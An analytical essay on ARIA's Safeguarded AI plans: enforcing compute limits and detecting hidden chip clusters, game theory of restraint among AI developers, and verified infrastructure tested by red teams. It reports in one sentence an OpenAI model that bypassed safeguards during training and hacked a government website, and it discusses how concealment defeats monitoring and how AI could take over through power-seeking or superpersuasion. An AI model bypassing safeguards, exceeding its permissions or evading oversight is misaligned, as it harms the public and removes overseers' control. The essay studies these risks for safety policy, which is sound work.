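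A missing chip has not necessarily been smuggled, because small companies lawfully buy chips without announcing it. But an outside developer would need only a tiny share of all chips. A cluster of 10,000 is about one in 2,000 of the total. A register that correctly located 99.9 per cent of chips would still miss about 20,000, enough for two such clusters.

Inspectors would have to search for the missing chips in other ways, which gets much harder as clusters become smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten measure cluster size in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. With 100, everything fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and millions of ordinary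 businesses each use a similar amount of electricity.

In one test, satellite detection found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have methods unknown to outside researchers. But nobody was trying to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a determined government or company might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

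They conclude that finding hidden computing capacity will be the first part of enforcement to fail as smaller clusters become dangerous. New chips are easier to control because so few factories can make them. In an emergency, governments could stop production altogether and have registered data centres switched off. However, their analysis covers only technical feasibility. Halting TSMC's production of AI chips would be technically possible long before any government was willing to order it.

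### A limit that has to keep falling

Smaller clusters become dangerous because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a run that needs C₀ FLOP today will need

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. Koopmanschap and Barten examine several sizes of cluster without estimating how fast the required size is falling, so the calculation below tries two rates, a threefold and a sixfold improvement each year. It assumes that an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak, and that the chips themselves do not improve.

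| When the developer trains the model | Computation needed | A cluster that could do it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | about nine and a half months |
| After four years at 3 times a year | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 H100s | about five weeks |
| After four years at 6 times a year | 8 × 10²² FLOP | 100 H100s | about three weeks |

Satellites would probably find the first cluster, while the last fits in the shipping container. At the slower rate, the cluster needed to train the model in a given time shrinks tenfold in just over two years. At the faster rate, this takes about 15 months. Better chips would shorten both periods, since the same container would hold more computing power.

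Dalrymple's expert board could respond by lowering the thresholds, but at the slower rate it would have to cut them by two thirds every year to keep covering the same model. The scheduled daily increases would work against those cuts. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the four proposals that name a figure would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover today's run in the table, but after four years at the slower rate, training the same model would take only an eighth of the limit.

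Lower thresholds bring more people under inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring clusters equivalent to as few as 16 H100s, which would take inspectors well beyond the big laboratories. Shavit opposes enforcing rules on small-scale training because it would mean policing what people do on their own computers, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Governments could try to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, but they would then be policing ideas, which are even harder to control than chips.

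*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes a more limited role for thresholds. Regulators would use them as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and would update them as the technology changes. This is sensible for regulating companies that cooperate, but much less useful against an outsider, because regulators can't apply the filter to a training run they don't know about.

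The case for worldwide limits is that they would give society time to prepare for each new ability before it became widely available. Shavit expects the most capable models to continue to need very large clusters. If so, inspectors could still monitor those models while smaller groups lagged some years behind. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews recent treaty proposals, also recommends a treaty built on a compute threshold. But if the limits only delay the spread of new abilities, their value depends on whether anyone finishes the defensive AI, or other good defences, in time.

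### How much leakage is too much

No system of monitoring will find everyone, so it matters how many missed projects the world could tolerate. Suppose that N outside projects each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵀ

If 20 projects each carry a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the total risk over 15 years is about 95 per cent. If the yearly risk is 0.01 per cent each, the total is about 3 per cent.

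In the more dangerous case, even very good policing would not be enough. If inspectors closed 19 of the 20 projects at the start, the last one would still have a 14 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within 15 years. In the safer case, many people might accept the 3 per cent risk and do without worldwide inspection. The cases differ in how capable an outsider's AI is and how well everybody else can withstand it, and a register of chips would not show either.

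Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. A government that thought them equally likely would face an average risk of about 49 per cent, nearly all of it from the more dangerous case. Even a government that thought outsiders were probably harmless would have good reason to police them.

Twenty is also arbitrary, and the number would tend to grow as training became cheaper. The risks are unlikely to be independent, because projects copy one another's methods. A single evasion could create many new outsiders, since anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without detection and run them on ordinary hardware.

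The 2023 plan could work only if the countries that control the chip supply joined, along with any country that could make its own chips or already has large stocks. The laboratories would also have to join, or their governments would have to bind them by law. National or international inspectors would monitor declared data centres, chip-producing countries would track new hardware, and intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres.

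Governments could force developers on their own territory to comply. They could pressure other countries by withholding chips and chipmaking machines, but this would do little against a developer that already had enough chips. Dalrymple did not say who would act against such a developer. A single developer that evaded the limits could cause a global catastrophe if its AI were capable enough, because the plan had no other protection until the defensive AI was running.

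## The 2024 bargain: making restraint the better choice for rivals

In the first Safeguarded AI thesis, published in February 2024, Dalrymple described how his research programme might lead rivals to prefer restraint, which would reduce the need for the pressure behind the 2023 plan. He called this the programme's "most aspirational theory of change".

The bargain starts with a worldwide scientific consensus. Researchers would have to agree that developers could confine frontier AI to systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and that such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI. They would also have to expect this defence within 15 years, and expect the systems to yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. By 2026 the programme's leaders thought such a consensus less likely.

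Dalrymple argued that if the consensus did form, restraint could become a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Such an agreement needs no one to enforce it, provided that the players see the stakes as the model assumes they do.

### The game behind the claim

An appendix to the thesis sets out a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Each player chooses once whether to use superhuman AI only behind the gatekeeper until the acute risk period is over (the safe design) or to race ahead without the gatekeeper (the mainstream design).

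Dalrymple gives a value of 1 to winning the race with mainstream AI that stays under control, and 0.1 to losing to a rival that does so. An accident is worth 0 to both players, whoever causes it. If the winning design is safe, the loser gets at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets, because that design is meant to serve all parties.

The safe design has a cost, which is the wait. Its value, as a fraction of having unconstrained AI immediately, is

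V = a(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where T is the length of the wait in years, a is the share of unconstrained AI's value that gated AI yields during it, and γ is the discount factor, the present worth of a pound that arrives in a year's time. Dalrymple took γ as 1/1.0533, using the American central bank's interest rate of 5.33 per cent to represent the impatience of large investors. For a successful programme he assumed a ten-year wait and a share of 16.9 per cent, which makes V about 0.66.

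He put the chance of an accident at 0.6 per cent with the safe design and 50 per cent with the mainstream one. The 50 per cent is a placeholder, which he calls "minimally confident" because it lies halfway between certain safety and certain disaster. Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. A player that chooses restraint while the other races wins only 5 per cent of the time. These assumptions give each player the following expected payoffs.

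| | The other player restrains | The other player races |
|---|---|---|
| This player restrains | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| This player races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51 comes almost entirely from a 95 per cent chance of winning, halved by the risk of an accident. It is less than 0.66, so a player that expects the other to show restraint should do the same. But a player that expects the other to race should also race, since 0.28 is better than 0.08. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

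A successful programme would make restraint possible but would not guarantee it. Under the payoffs in the table, a player should choose restraint only if it is at least 57 per cent sure that the other player will too.

### Thirty years, or thirteen

According to Dalrymple, people in 2024 thought the safe route would take 30 years and in the meantime yield 3 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. On those terms, each player would prefer both racing to both showing restraint, which is called deadlock. He hoped a successful programme would lead people to expect 13 years and 6 per cent instead, though he expected the reality to be better still.

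The prisoner's dilemma lies between the stag hunt and deadlock. Both players would do better if both restrained, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. With an interim share of 5 per cent, the model gives a stag hunt for waits of up to about 14 years, a prisoner's dilemma for waits of about 14 to 27 years, and deadlock for longer waits. The thesis's headline conditions are therefore slightly generous, because a 15-year wait would need an interim share of about 9 per cent to produce a stag hunt.

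The two conditions can also substitute for each other. If gated AI earned nothing in the meantime, restraint would still be an equilibrium for waits of up to 13 years. If it earned about 51 per cent of unconstrained AI's value, restraint would be an equilibrium however long the wait. But raising the interim share from nothing to 5 per cent extends the maximum wait by only one year.

Players act on what they believe, so the perceived 13 years and 6 per cent matter more than the better reality. At those perceived values, restraint is only slightly better than defection, yielding 0.53 against 0.50. Meeting the thesis's conditions would create a cooperative equilibrium, but each player would need to be about 87 per cent sure of the other's restraint before joining in, so modest suspicion could destroy it.

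### An illustration of the price of waiting

The next calculation is a separate illustration and does not appear in the thesis. It considers a rival that is certain to win if it defects, and asks how dangerous it must believe unconstrained AI to be before it prefers to wait. Waiting is worth V, while defecting is worth 1 − p, where p is the chance of catastrophe. If waiting carries no risk of its own, the rival holds back only when p is greater than

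(1 − a)(1 − γᵀ)

The table gives this break-even risk for an interim share of 5 per cent.

| Yearly discount rate | 5-year wait | 10-year wait | 15-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 5.33% (the thesis's rate) | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| 10% | 36% | 58% | 72% |

At the thesis's discount rate, having everything after 15 years is worth 49 per cent as much as having it now, so the rival holds back only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 51 per cent. For a 5-year wait, the threshold is 22 per cent. Rounding the rate down to 5 per cent lowers the thresholds to 49 and 21 per cent.

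A government that cares about its citizens' grandchildren might use the top row. A company whose investors want their money back within a few years would use a row nearer the bottom, and would have to think catastrophe much more likely than not before it accepted a long wait. Two rivals who agree completely about the danger could therefore still disagree about whether to stop.

The calculation so far assumes that nobody stops the defector. If the other parties have a probability d of discovering its project in time to shut it down and leave it with nothing, defection is worth (1 − d)(1 − p). For the 15-year wait, a 30 per cent chance of discovery lowers the break-even risk from 51 to 31 per cent. If the chance of discovery is above 51 per cent, even a rival that sees no danger in AI does better by waiting.

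The prospect of discovery deters defection much less if the others can respond only by racing too. The defector then has an even chance of winning and, with second place worth 0.1 as in the thesis, an expected payoff of 0.55(1 − p). A 30 per cent chance of discovery lowers the break-even risk only to 44 per cent. Even certain discovery leaves it at 12 per cent, so a rival that thinks the risk is lower than that will still defect.

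Inspectors of the kind the 2023 plan called for could discover the project, but shutting it down requires someone with power over its owner. A bargain that depends only on the threat of a renewed race does not require such power, though it holds only among players who are already fairly frightened.

### Rivals who see less danger

In the thesis's game, with the ten-year wait, a player that estimates the risk of an accident at below about 34 per cent does better by racing, even if the other player restrains itself. At an estimated risk of 10 per cent, racing against a restrained opponent is worth 0.89, while restraining itself too is worth 0.66. Plenty of people who take AI risk seriously would estimate the risk at below 34 per cent.

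Dalrymple had addressed this question in the 2023 explainer by Kolly and Segerie. He expected decision-makers to prefer a coalition to a race if they had a good account of how the coalition would govern the result to everyone's benefit, and if they believed that even the winner of a race would face a nontrivial chance of existential catastrophe. He was more optimistic than some that they already believed this or soon would. But his game requires them to believe in something much worse than a nontrivial chance.

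Fear of an accident does not always produce restraint. With the other numbers unchanged, a player does better to race if its rival is racing, until the risk of an accident reaches about 93 per cent. A player that holds back alone barely reduces the danger, because its rival will probably win and run the same risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues against the common expectation that a large enough catastrophe would deter anyone. In its model, the disadvantage of coming second drives rivals to deploy early however large the shared disaster would be. A small change to the thesis's game shows how this can happen. If a restrained player had no chance of beating a racer, instead of a 5 per cent chance, it would face the same 50 per cent risk whether it raced or not. The size of the disaster would then cancel out of the comparison, and only the prize would affect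 the player's choice.

The heads of leading laboratories have talked as if they were in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer this as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements don't commit either man to anything, but they are some evidence that the companies keep going more because they fear their competitors won't stop than because they doubt the danger.

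### More than two developers

Adding players makes that fear more reasonable. Suppose a developer has five rivals who decide independently, and any one of them could spoil the bargain by racing. To be 57 per cent sure that all five will show restraint, the developer must be about 89 per cent sure of each. With ten rivals, it must be about 95 per cent sure of each.

The best-known model of an AI race has any number of competitors. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published it in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice*, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets it out. Each developer has a capability c, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows development, so each developer's score is

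score = c − s

The developer with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves everybody with nothing. Dalrymple's players choose between two designs, whereas developers in this game can give up safety a little at a time. Each cut in safety improves a developer's chance of winning and encourages the others to cut safety too.

What happens next depends on how bad it is to lose. Take two developers who know each other's capabilities, and let losing to a safe winner be worth b. A follower that wants to win must set its safety below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. A short calculation shows that the follower has no reason to do this as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

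(gap in capability) / (1 − b)

or 1, if that is smaller. With a gap of 0.2 and Dalrymple's figure of 0.1 for second place, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.22, which leaves a 78 per cent chance of disaster. If second place is worth 0.9, the leader can be completely safe. Sharing the gains can therefore do as much as reducing the cost of safety, and it is why so much in Dalrymple's game depends on the assumption that the loser to a safe design keeps 99 per cent.

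With more developers, the capability gap between the top two is usually smaller. If each developer's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is a third with two developers and a tenth with nine. If second place is worth 0.1, a leader with the average gap could maintain a safety level of up to 0.37 with two developers and 0.11 with nine.

Restraint can be possible even among many firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's July 2026 model, each firm keeps developing until it decides to stop for good, and every firm sees at once when another stops. They show that the race then cannot go past a certain point, however many firms take part. At that point the last firm still running would want to stop, so the firm before it can stop safely, and so on back through the whole group. The result limits how far the race goes but does not guarantee that it is safe, and it depends on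 every firm seeing everything immediately.

### Hidden progress

Developers usually have better models internally than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how this affects restraint. The paper came out in September, after Amodei called for developers to slow frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up. Other American AI leaders soon supported his call.

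Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, and can pause or start again whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the better firm's technology stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. Let u be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, w the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's, and h the average danger of racing, suitably weighted over time. The results have this form:

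- If h is below (1 − g)(u − w), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint restraint is not.
- If h is between (1 − g)(u − w) and (1 − g)u, both are equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)u, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In one of the paper's examples, g is one half, u is 2, w is 1 and h is 0.9, so the case falls in the middle range. Both firms would be better off if both went at the speed of safety research. But if its rival is determined to race, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its current profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. Racing therefore gives the leader 1.5 per cent more, which is enough to keep the race going.

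Faster safety research widens the range in which restraint is an equilibrium, which supports Dalrymple's reason for funding it. However, at some levels of danger, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development. Even if the technical work succeeded, the rivals would therefore still have to find a way to trust each other.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases its model. In the middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is shorter than a critical length. With a longer delay, a firm that cheats can build a lead worth having even after its rival notices and starts to race. If the danger is high enough, restraint can last however long the delay is, because a firm that might cheat also fears a race.

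The first thesis would have done little to shorten this delay. Dalrymple wanted the modelling language and proof checker to be public, but the work on training capable AI would happen in a secure facility, because its results would also make AI easier to misuse. This secrecy is sensible, but it would keep a foreign government from knowing how far the work had progressed.

Faster detection is usually better, but not always. In the July model, Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that the other will never stop. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. A moderate improvement in monitoring can then rule out immediate stopping, because each firm becomes more willing to wait for proof that the other has stopped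 before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is very fast.

### People with no stake in the bargain

All these models assume that each developer wants to survive and prosper. Like Drexler's bargain between states, they provide no reason for restraint to a group that wants a catastrophe or to an AI that has escaped its owners.

Such outsiders also weaken the bargain among everyone else. Suppose, as a rough extension of the thesis's game, that an outsider might cause a catastrophe while the two players wait, and that a player who defects would finish before the outsider does. If the outsider's chance of causing a catastrophe over the ten-year wait is above about 23 per cent, or 2.5 per cent a year, mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium, and even two players that trust each other completely have a reason to race. With the perceived wait of 13 years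 and a 6 per cent share, the limit falls to about 6 per cent over the whole wait.

The players therefore need to keep outsiders weak for their agreement to last. Defences could achieve this, but until those are ready the players would have to watch for dangerous projects and close them down. Members join the agreement voluntarily, but the people whose computers they search may never have been asked for their consent.

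### Better for everyone who has to adopt it

Dalrymple had been looking for a bargain of this kind since 2022. In *AI Neorealism* he judged an AI strategy by whether it is a strong Pareto improvement for those who must adopt it, meaning that each of them can expect to do better with it than without it. A plan that benefits humanity as a whole but leaves one indispensable government worse off fails this test.

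The 2024 game easily meets the criterion, since both players get 0.66 from mutual restraint and 0.28 from a race. A prisoner's dilemma also meets it, even though each player would still break the agreement. The criterion identifies agreements that everyone has reason to sign, but not necessarily to keep. The thesis was right to use an equilibrium, which is a stricter test because it requires that players also have reason to keep the agreement. If an agreement passes only the weaker test, the signatories need an enforcer, and they all have reason to want one.

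Dalrymple's result also depends on both players having an equal chance in a race. If a clear leader expects to win 90 per cent of the time and puts the risk of an accident at 25 per cent, a race is worth 0.68 to it. That is slightly more than it would get from mutual restraint, so it gains nothing from the agreement. Its weaker rival can expect only 0.14 from a race and would gladly sign. The others could offer the leader a larger share, but they would have to do so before it became certain of its lead.

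It also matters who "must adopt" a strategy. The criterion does not require anyone to make countries without advanced AI better off, because those countries cannot spoil the bargain. In the explainer by Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple suggests that the architecture could make the regulation of computing power about fairness and public benefit as well as safety. He acknowledges that somebody would then have to decide who has real bargaining power, and mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possibilities.

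### The cost of a provably safe factory

The bargain's appeal depends on what gated AI can do. A reviewer whose comments are printed under Kolly and Segerie's explainer asked how anyone would design a superhumanly efficient factory that produces robots, and prove that it is safe. The reviewer found it "quite implausible" that Dalrymple's method could do this, and considered running such a factory the minimum AI must be able to do to be useful. The reviewer also asked about household robots that do chores and AI that writes software for people's computers, and doubted that governments and companies would accept the necessary safety tax even if the technical parts worked.

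A factory is much harder to specify than a power grid. The proof would have to cover the factory's machines, their software and the people around them. It might also have to cover what the factory's robots do after they are sold. A proof that covered only the factory would be easier to find, but it would leave out most of the harm people worry about.

This objection does surprisingly little to undermine the thesis's game. Restraint is an equilibrium there even though Dalrymple's programme, when successful, yields only 16.9 per cent of unconstrained AI's value, a safety tax of 83 per cent. Gated AI could reach that 16.9 per cent without provably safe robot factories if it managed grids, supply chains and clinical trials well enough.

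The bargain holds up less well if the wait is long. If defending humanity requires mass-produced equipment, and gated AI cannot run the factories, the wait becomes longer. The reviewer went further and took the architecture to be permanent, since it does not allow AI to automate safety research safely. Gated AI would then have to deliver about half the value of unconstrained AI for ever, which is a lot to require of a method that may not be able to certify a factory. Dalrymple answers in the thesis that the restrictions are temporary, because the defences built during the wait would make it safe to lift them. The objection therefore depends on whether gated AI can build those defences, which a demonstration on a national grid would not show.

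Dalrymple expected critics to say that certified AI would never be competitive, and designed the programme to test this. One part was to train a controller in simulation that was safer and performed better than uncertified alternatives. Another was to get an organisation to use a gated system in production. He targeted businesses where reliability is important, and explicitly excluded entertainment, media, advertising and sales.

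This choice makes the 5 per cent easier to reach but leaves large markets to ungated AI. It also exposes a weakness in how the game measures value, because the interim share assumes that both players restrain and so no ungated competitor is selling to the same customers. If there is such a competitor, the share falls just when the owners of gated AI are deciding whether to continue.

Speed makes the competition harder for safe developers. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race as a number of development steps, in which safe developers pay an extra cost and move at speed 1 while unsafe ones move faster. An unsafe developer moving at speed 1.5 finishes when a safe one has completed two thirds of the steps. In the model, the risk falls only on the unsafe developer, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. A company selling ungated AI that endangers everyone has a weaker reason, because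 it keeps the profit but shares the danger with its competitors.

One of the explainer's authors later wrote that he didn't recommend more projects of this kind to policymakers mainly because there were no prototypes at all. Another commenter then pointed to a new ARIA funding call that mentioned testing the gatekeeper in a video game. That test would be useful, although a video game is very different from a robot factory. The bargain depends on rivals believing in the 15 years and the 5 per cent, and they have little basis for believing in either until somebody builds something closer to a robot factory.

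The bargain works only if every company or state with a realistic chance of winning the race joins, including the current leader, which has the least to gain. Members can check one another's certificates, but in the thesis's plan nobody is responsible for looking for hidden projects. If a member leaves, the others can only threaten to race, unless they also have the power to shut its project down. By the thesis's numbers, one outsider that succeeds with mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and if its AI stays under control, everyone else keeps a tenth of what they might have had.

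## The 2026 revision: infrastructure built to withstand ungated AI

In Safeguarded AI's second thesis, of May 2026, Ammann turned the programme towards societal resilience because rivals had become less likely to agree on the gatekeeper in time. Societal resilience means a society's ability to keep working under attack. The new plan strengthens what an AI might attack, beginning with software, rather than restricting what the AI may do, as the first plan does. It could therefore work without any agreement from the AI's developer.

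### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one organisation to develop the specialised AI the gatekeeper needed, with applications due by 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues that he would probably turn down every applicant. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon without ARIA's help. One colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the agency did. The £18 million went into tools for writing and checking proofs.

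Dalrymple was responding to the previous year's leading models, all of which had been more capable than he expected. Tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, suggested the same trend.

Fast progress also undercut the plan for demonstrating gated AI. ARIA had wanted to show companies a way of deploying AI that was far less risky than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan made most sense if developers might hold back their most dangerous models from the public. ARIA now concedes on its programme page that events have falsified that hypothesis. The agency cancelled a planned round of work on physical systems, let the existing projects finish, and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity.

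Under the new plan, AI systems from ordinary laboratories can do much of the work by writing software and searching for proofs, which a small checker then tests, as in the original plan. Dalrymple expects the laboratories to train their next models on the toolkit too, because a proof has to cover every case, which makes it harder to fake than a passing test. He calls this a win for both sides, but it also means a programme intended to restrain ungated AI may help make it more capable.

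Dalrymple's hopes have also changed. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent and looks to coalitions of aligned AIs. Such coalitions are closer to Drexler's picture of many good systems restraining a few bad ones than to a universal gatekeeper.

### Protection without the developer's consent

A power company's control room might once have sent instructions to a substation along a dedicated wire. Many such connections now run over the internet, where anybody can try to interfere with them. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was to secure them with a formally verified firewall, which is software that decides which messages to let through, backed by a mathematical proof that it follows its specification.

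Each end of the connection could have such a firewall, with the old equipment left in place behind it. If an AI in another country sent the substation a forged instruction, the firewall would discard it. The AI's developer would not have to cooperate, and a more capable AI would also fail to get a forged instruction through, provided the proof covered every message anyone could send.

The original plan required a handful of developers to hold back, and a single refusal could undo much of the benefit. The new plan requires the owners of power stations, hospitals and widely used software to act. There are far more of them, but a water company with a good firewall is safer even if its neighbour has none. Owners also have the right to alter their own systems, which removes part of Byrnes's worry about defenders who need other people's permission.

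In *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (Future of Life Institute Podcast, 2026), Ammann discusses two outcomes to avoid, domination and chaos. Hardening is attractive for avoiding both because it makes attacks less harmful without giving anyone power over every developer.

The plan also requires defence to be easier than attack, at least in software. In its cybersecurity call of May 2026, ARIA argues that it can be, and attributes attackers' many-to-one advantage to the way people currently build software. An attacker succeeds by finding an input that makes a program do something its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify everything the program may do, and prove that it never does anything else, no such input exists.

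### The drone and the helicopter

The best evidence for this argument comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme which the American military research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the programme's work on a small drone and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

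Professional attackers, called the Red Team, began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to the drone in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves.

The engineers then rebuilt most of the drone's software, using programming languages that rule out memory errors. In a memory error, a program reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use, and attackers can often exploit this to run their own code. The new system had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and the engineers proved three properties of it:

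- The software is free of memory errors.
- The drone discards any message that is malformed or does not come from an authenticated sender.
- Any valid message that reaches the drone eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

The Red Team came back for another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not break in wirelessly.

In the next phase, the engineers made the test more realistic by adding unverified software, a camera application that ran in its own compartment on the drone's computer. A verified microkernel called seL4 kept the compartment separate from the flight-critical software. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. This time the attackers started with full administrator control of the compartment. They destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not escape the compartment or disturb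 the flying. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

The last phase dealt with sabotage from within. The helicopter received malicious software from a supposedly disloyal maintenance worker and from a camera infected before delivery. Neither attack could make the helicopter leave its permitted area, because a verified monitor overrode any command to do so.

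The compartments matter for infrastructure because no power company could verify all its software. Fisher and colleagues compare the method to protecting an old building from earthquakes by rebuilding its foundations and putting the original structure back on top. They also advise against verifying existing code, since writing a program and its proof together is easier. A new firewall in front of old equipment fits both the comparison and the advice.

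The security tests left out some kinds of attack. The Red Team was not allowed physical access to the vehicles, and the engineers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The proofs also don't cover messages that never arrive, so an enemy could still jam the drone's radio. A substation that depends on regular instructions might fail in much the same way if an attacker flooded its connection with traffic.

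Six weeks of failed attacks by human experts would be weak evidence about what an advanced AI could do. The proofs are better evidence because they also cover attacks the Red Team never thought of, but only if the engineers' assumptions are correct.

### Ways around a correct proof

A test of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, shows how those assumptions can fail. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert, which came with a proof of correctness. As Fisher and colleagues explain, CompCert's bugs were outside the proof, in a part that its author had not verified and in its description of the hardware. Six years of computer time spent on testing found no errors in its verified core of the kind Regehr found in every other compiler.

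In its call, ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that send data to a computer and exploit the way its code behaves. This excludes tricking staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as secrets that leak through a chip's power use. A determined attacker will look for these routes. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost would remain even if all software were verified and perfect.

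Attackers would also adapt. If the share is 35 per cent, and half of the attacks blocked by verified software would instead succeed by another route and cause the same losses, the saving falls to about 18 per cent. ARIA replies that closing off one route lets defenders concentrate on the others and makes a successful attack more expensive. That is a good reason to do the work, but the work would still fall well short of making outside developers harmless.

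The specification may also contain a mistake. Designers could prove that a firewall passes only authorised commands, but overlook that one of those commands damages a pump when someone repeats it quickly. If a thousand water companies used that firewall, an attacker who noticed the omission could damage pumps at all of them. ARIA prefers components that protect many systems at once, which spreads the benefit of a proof quickly but spreads any mistake in the specification just as widely. Drexler's argument for independent critics also favours using more than one design.

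ARIA tries to catch such mistakes by requiring its teams to publish their specifications and proofs, and by paying an independent Red Team to attack their work. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, the Red Team attacks for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the lessons. ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight projects, whose targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. It has not yet announced any Red Team results, so HACMS remains the main practical evidence.

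### Five threats

Dalrymple's *AI Neorealism* lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe that life on Earth never recovers from. Verified infrastructure can help only where the danger has to pass through a hardened computer.

Misuse means an AI helps a person or group destroy the world or take it over permanently. Hardened software would hinder a terrorist who wanted an AI to break into chemical plants, but it would not stop one who wanted the AI to design a disease. The software would also protect whoever controls the infrastructure, which is a serious drawback if that is a government or company trying to take over.

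In the power-seeking case, an AI destroys or takes over the world on its own initiative, using advanced means of force. Some AI systems have already broken into computers without anyone telling them to. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) describes one case, which emerged in September 2026, of an OpenAI model that bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. Verified software could keep a power-seeking AI out of the computers and weapons systems it tried to use.

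ARIA's call also suggests confining AI agents directly. An agent would hold unforgeable digital tokens for the files, tools and network connections it may use, and could reach nothing else even if it turned hostile. This would be a smaller version of the gatekeeper, with a proof about the agent's permissions rather than the consequences of its actions. But outside developers could leave it out, just as they could leave out the gatekeeper. Their AI might also rent computers legally or build its own equipment, which no firewall would prevent.

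In the economic squeeze, which is slower, AI systems acquire nearly all the means of production through transactions that are "individually innocent", until people have little influence over the future. A verified payment system would not prevent this, because it would process each transaction correctly. Verification could even speed up the squeeze, because one aim of the second thesis is to let businesses use AI where people now have to supervise each step. Ammann recognises the danger and asks whether institutions can absorb the technology without losing the ways people keep them in line with human interests. A proof about software cannot settle such questions, though ARIA has funded social research on them.

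An AI capable of superpersuasion could write messages that reliably make people adopt whatever goals it chooses. If it persuaded an engineer to send a harmful command, the substation's firewall would accept the command because the engineer is authorised. If dangerous commands needed a second person's approval, the AI could persuade that person too. ARIA's claim does not cover even ordinary trickery of staff.

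Verified infrastructure would help most with the security dilemma, in which new technology makes attack easier than defence and AIs that are only partly aligned cannot make credible promises to one another. Each side's military then has reason to strike first and retaliate ever more violently. If both countries have hardened their power grids and military communications, neither would gain much from a surprise cyberattack, and both would have less reason to fear one. Published proofs would let each country check the other's defensive software without learning its secret keys.

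This depends on both sides hardening their infrastructure at about the same time. A country that finished first might feel freer to attack, since it would have less to fear from retaliation. If drones or engineered diseases still favoured the attacker, the dilemma would continue with those weapons.

### Proofs about living things

Fisher and colleagues say that building accurate models of real systems is one of the main unsolved problems in formal verification, and all their examples are computer components.

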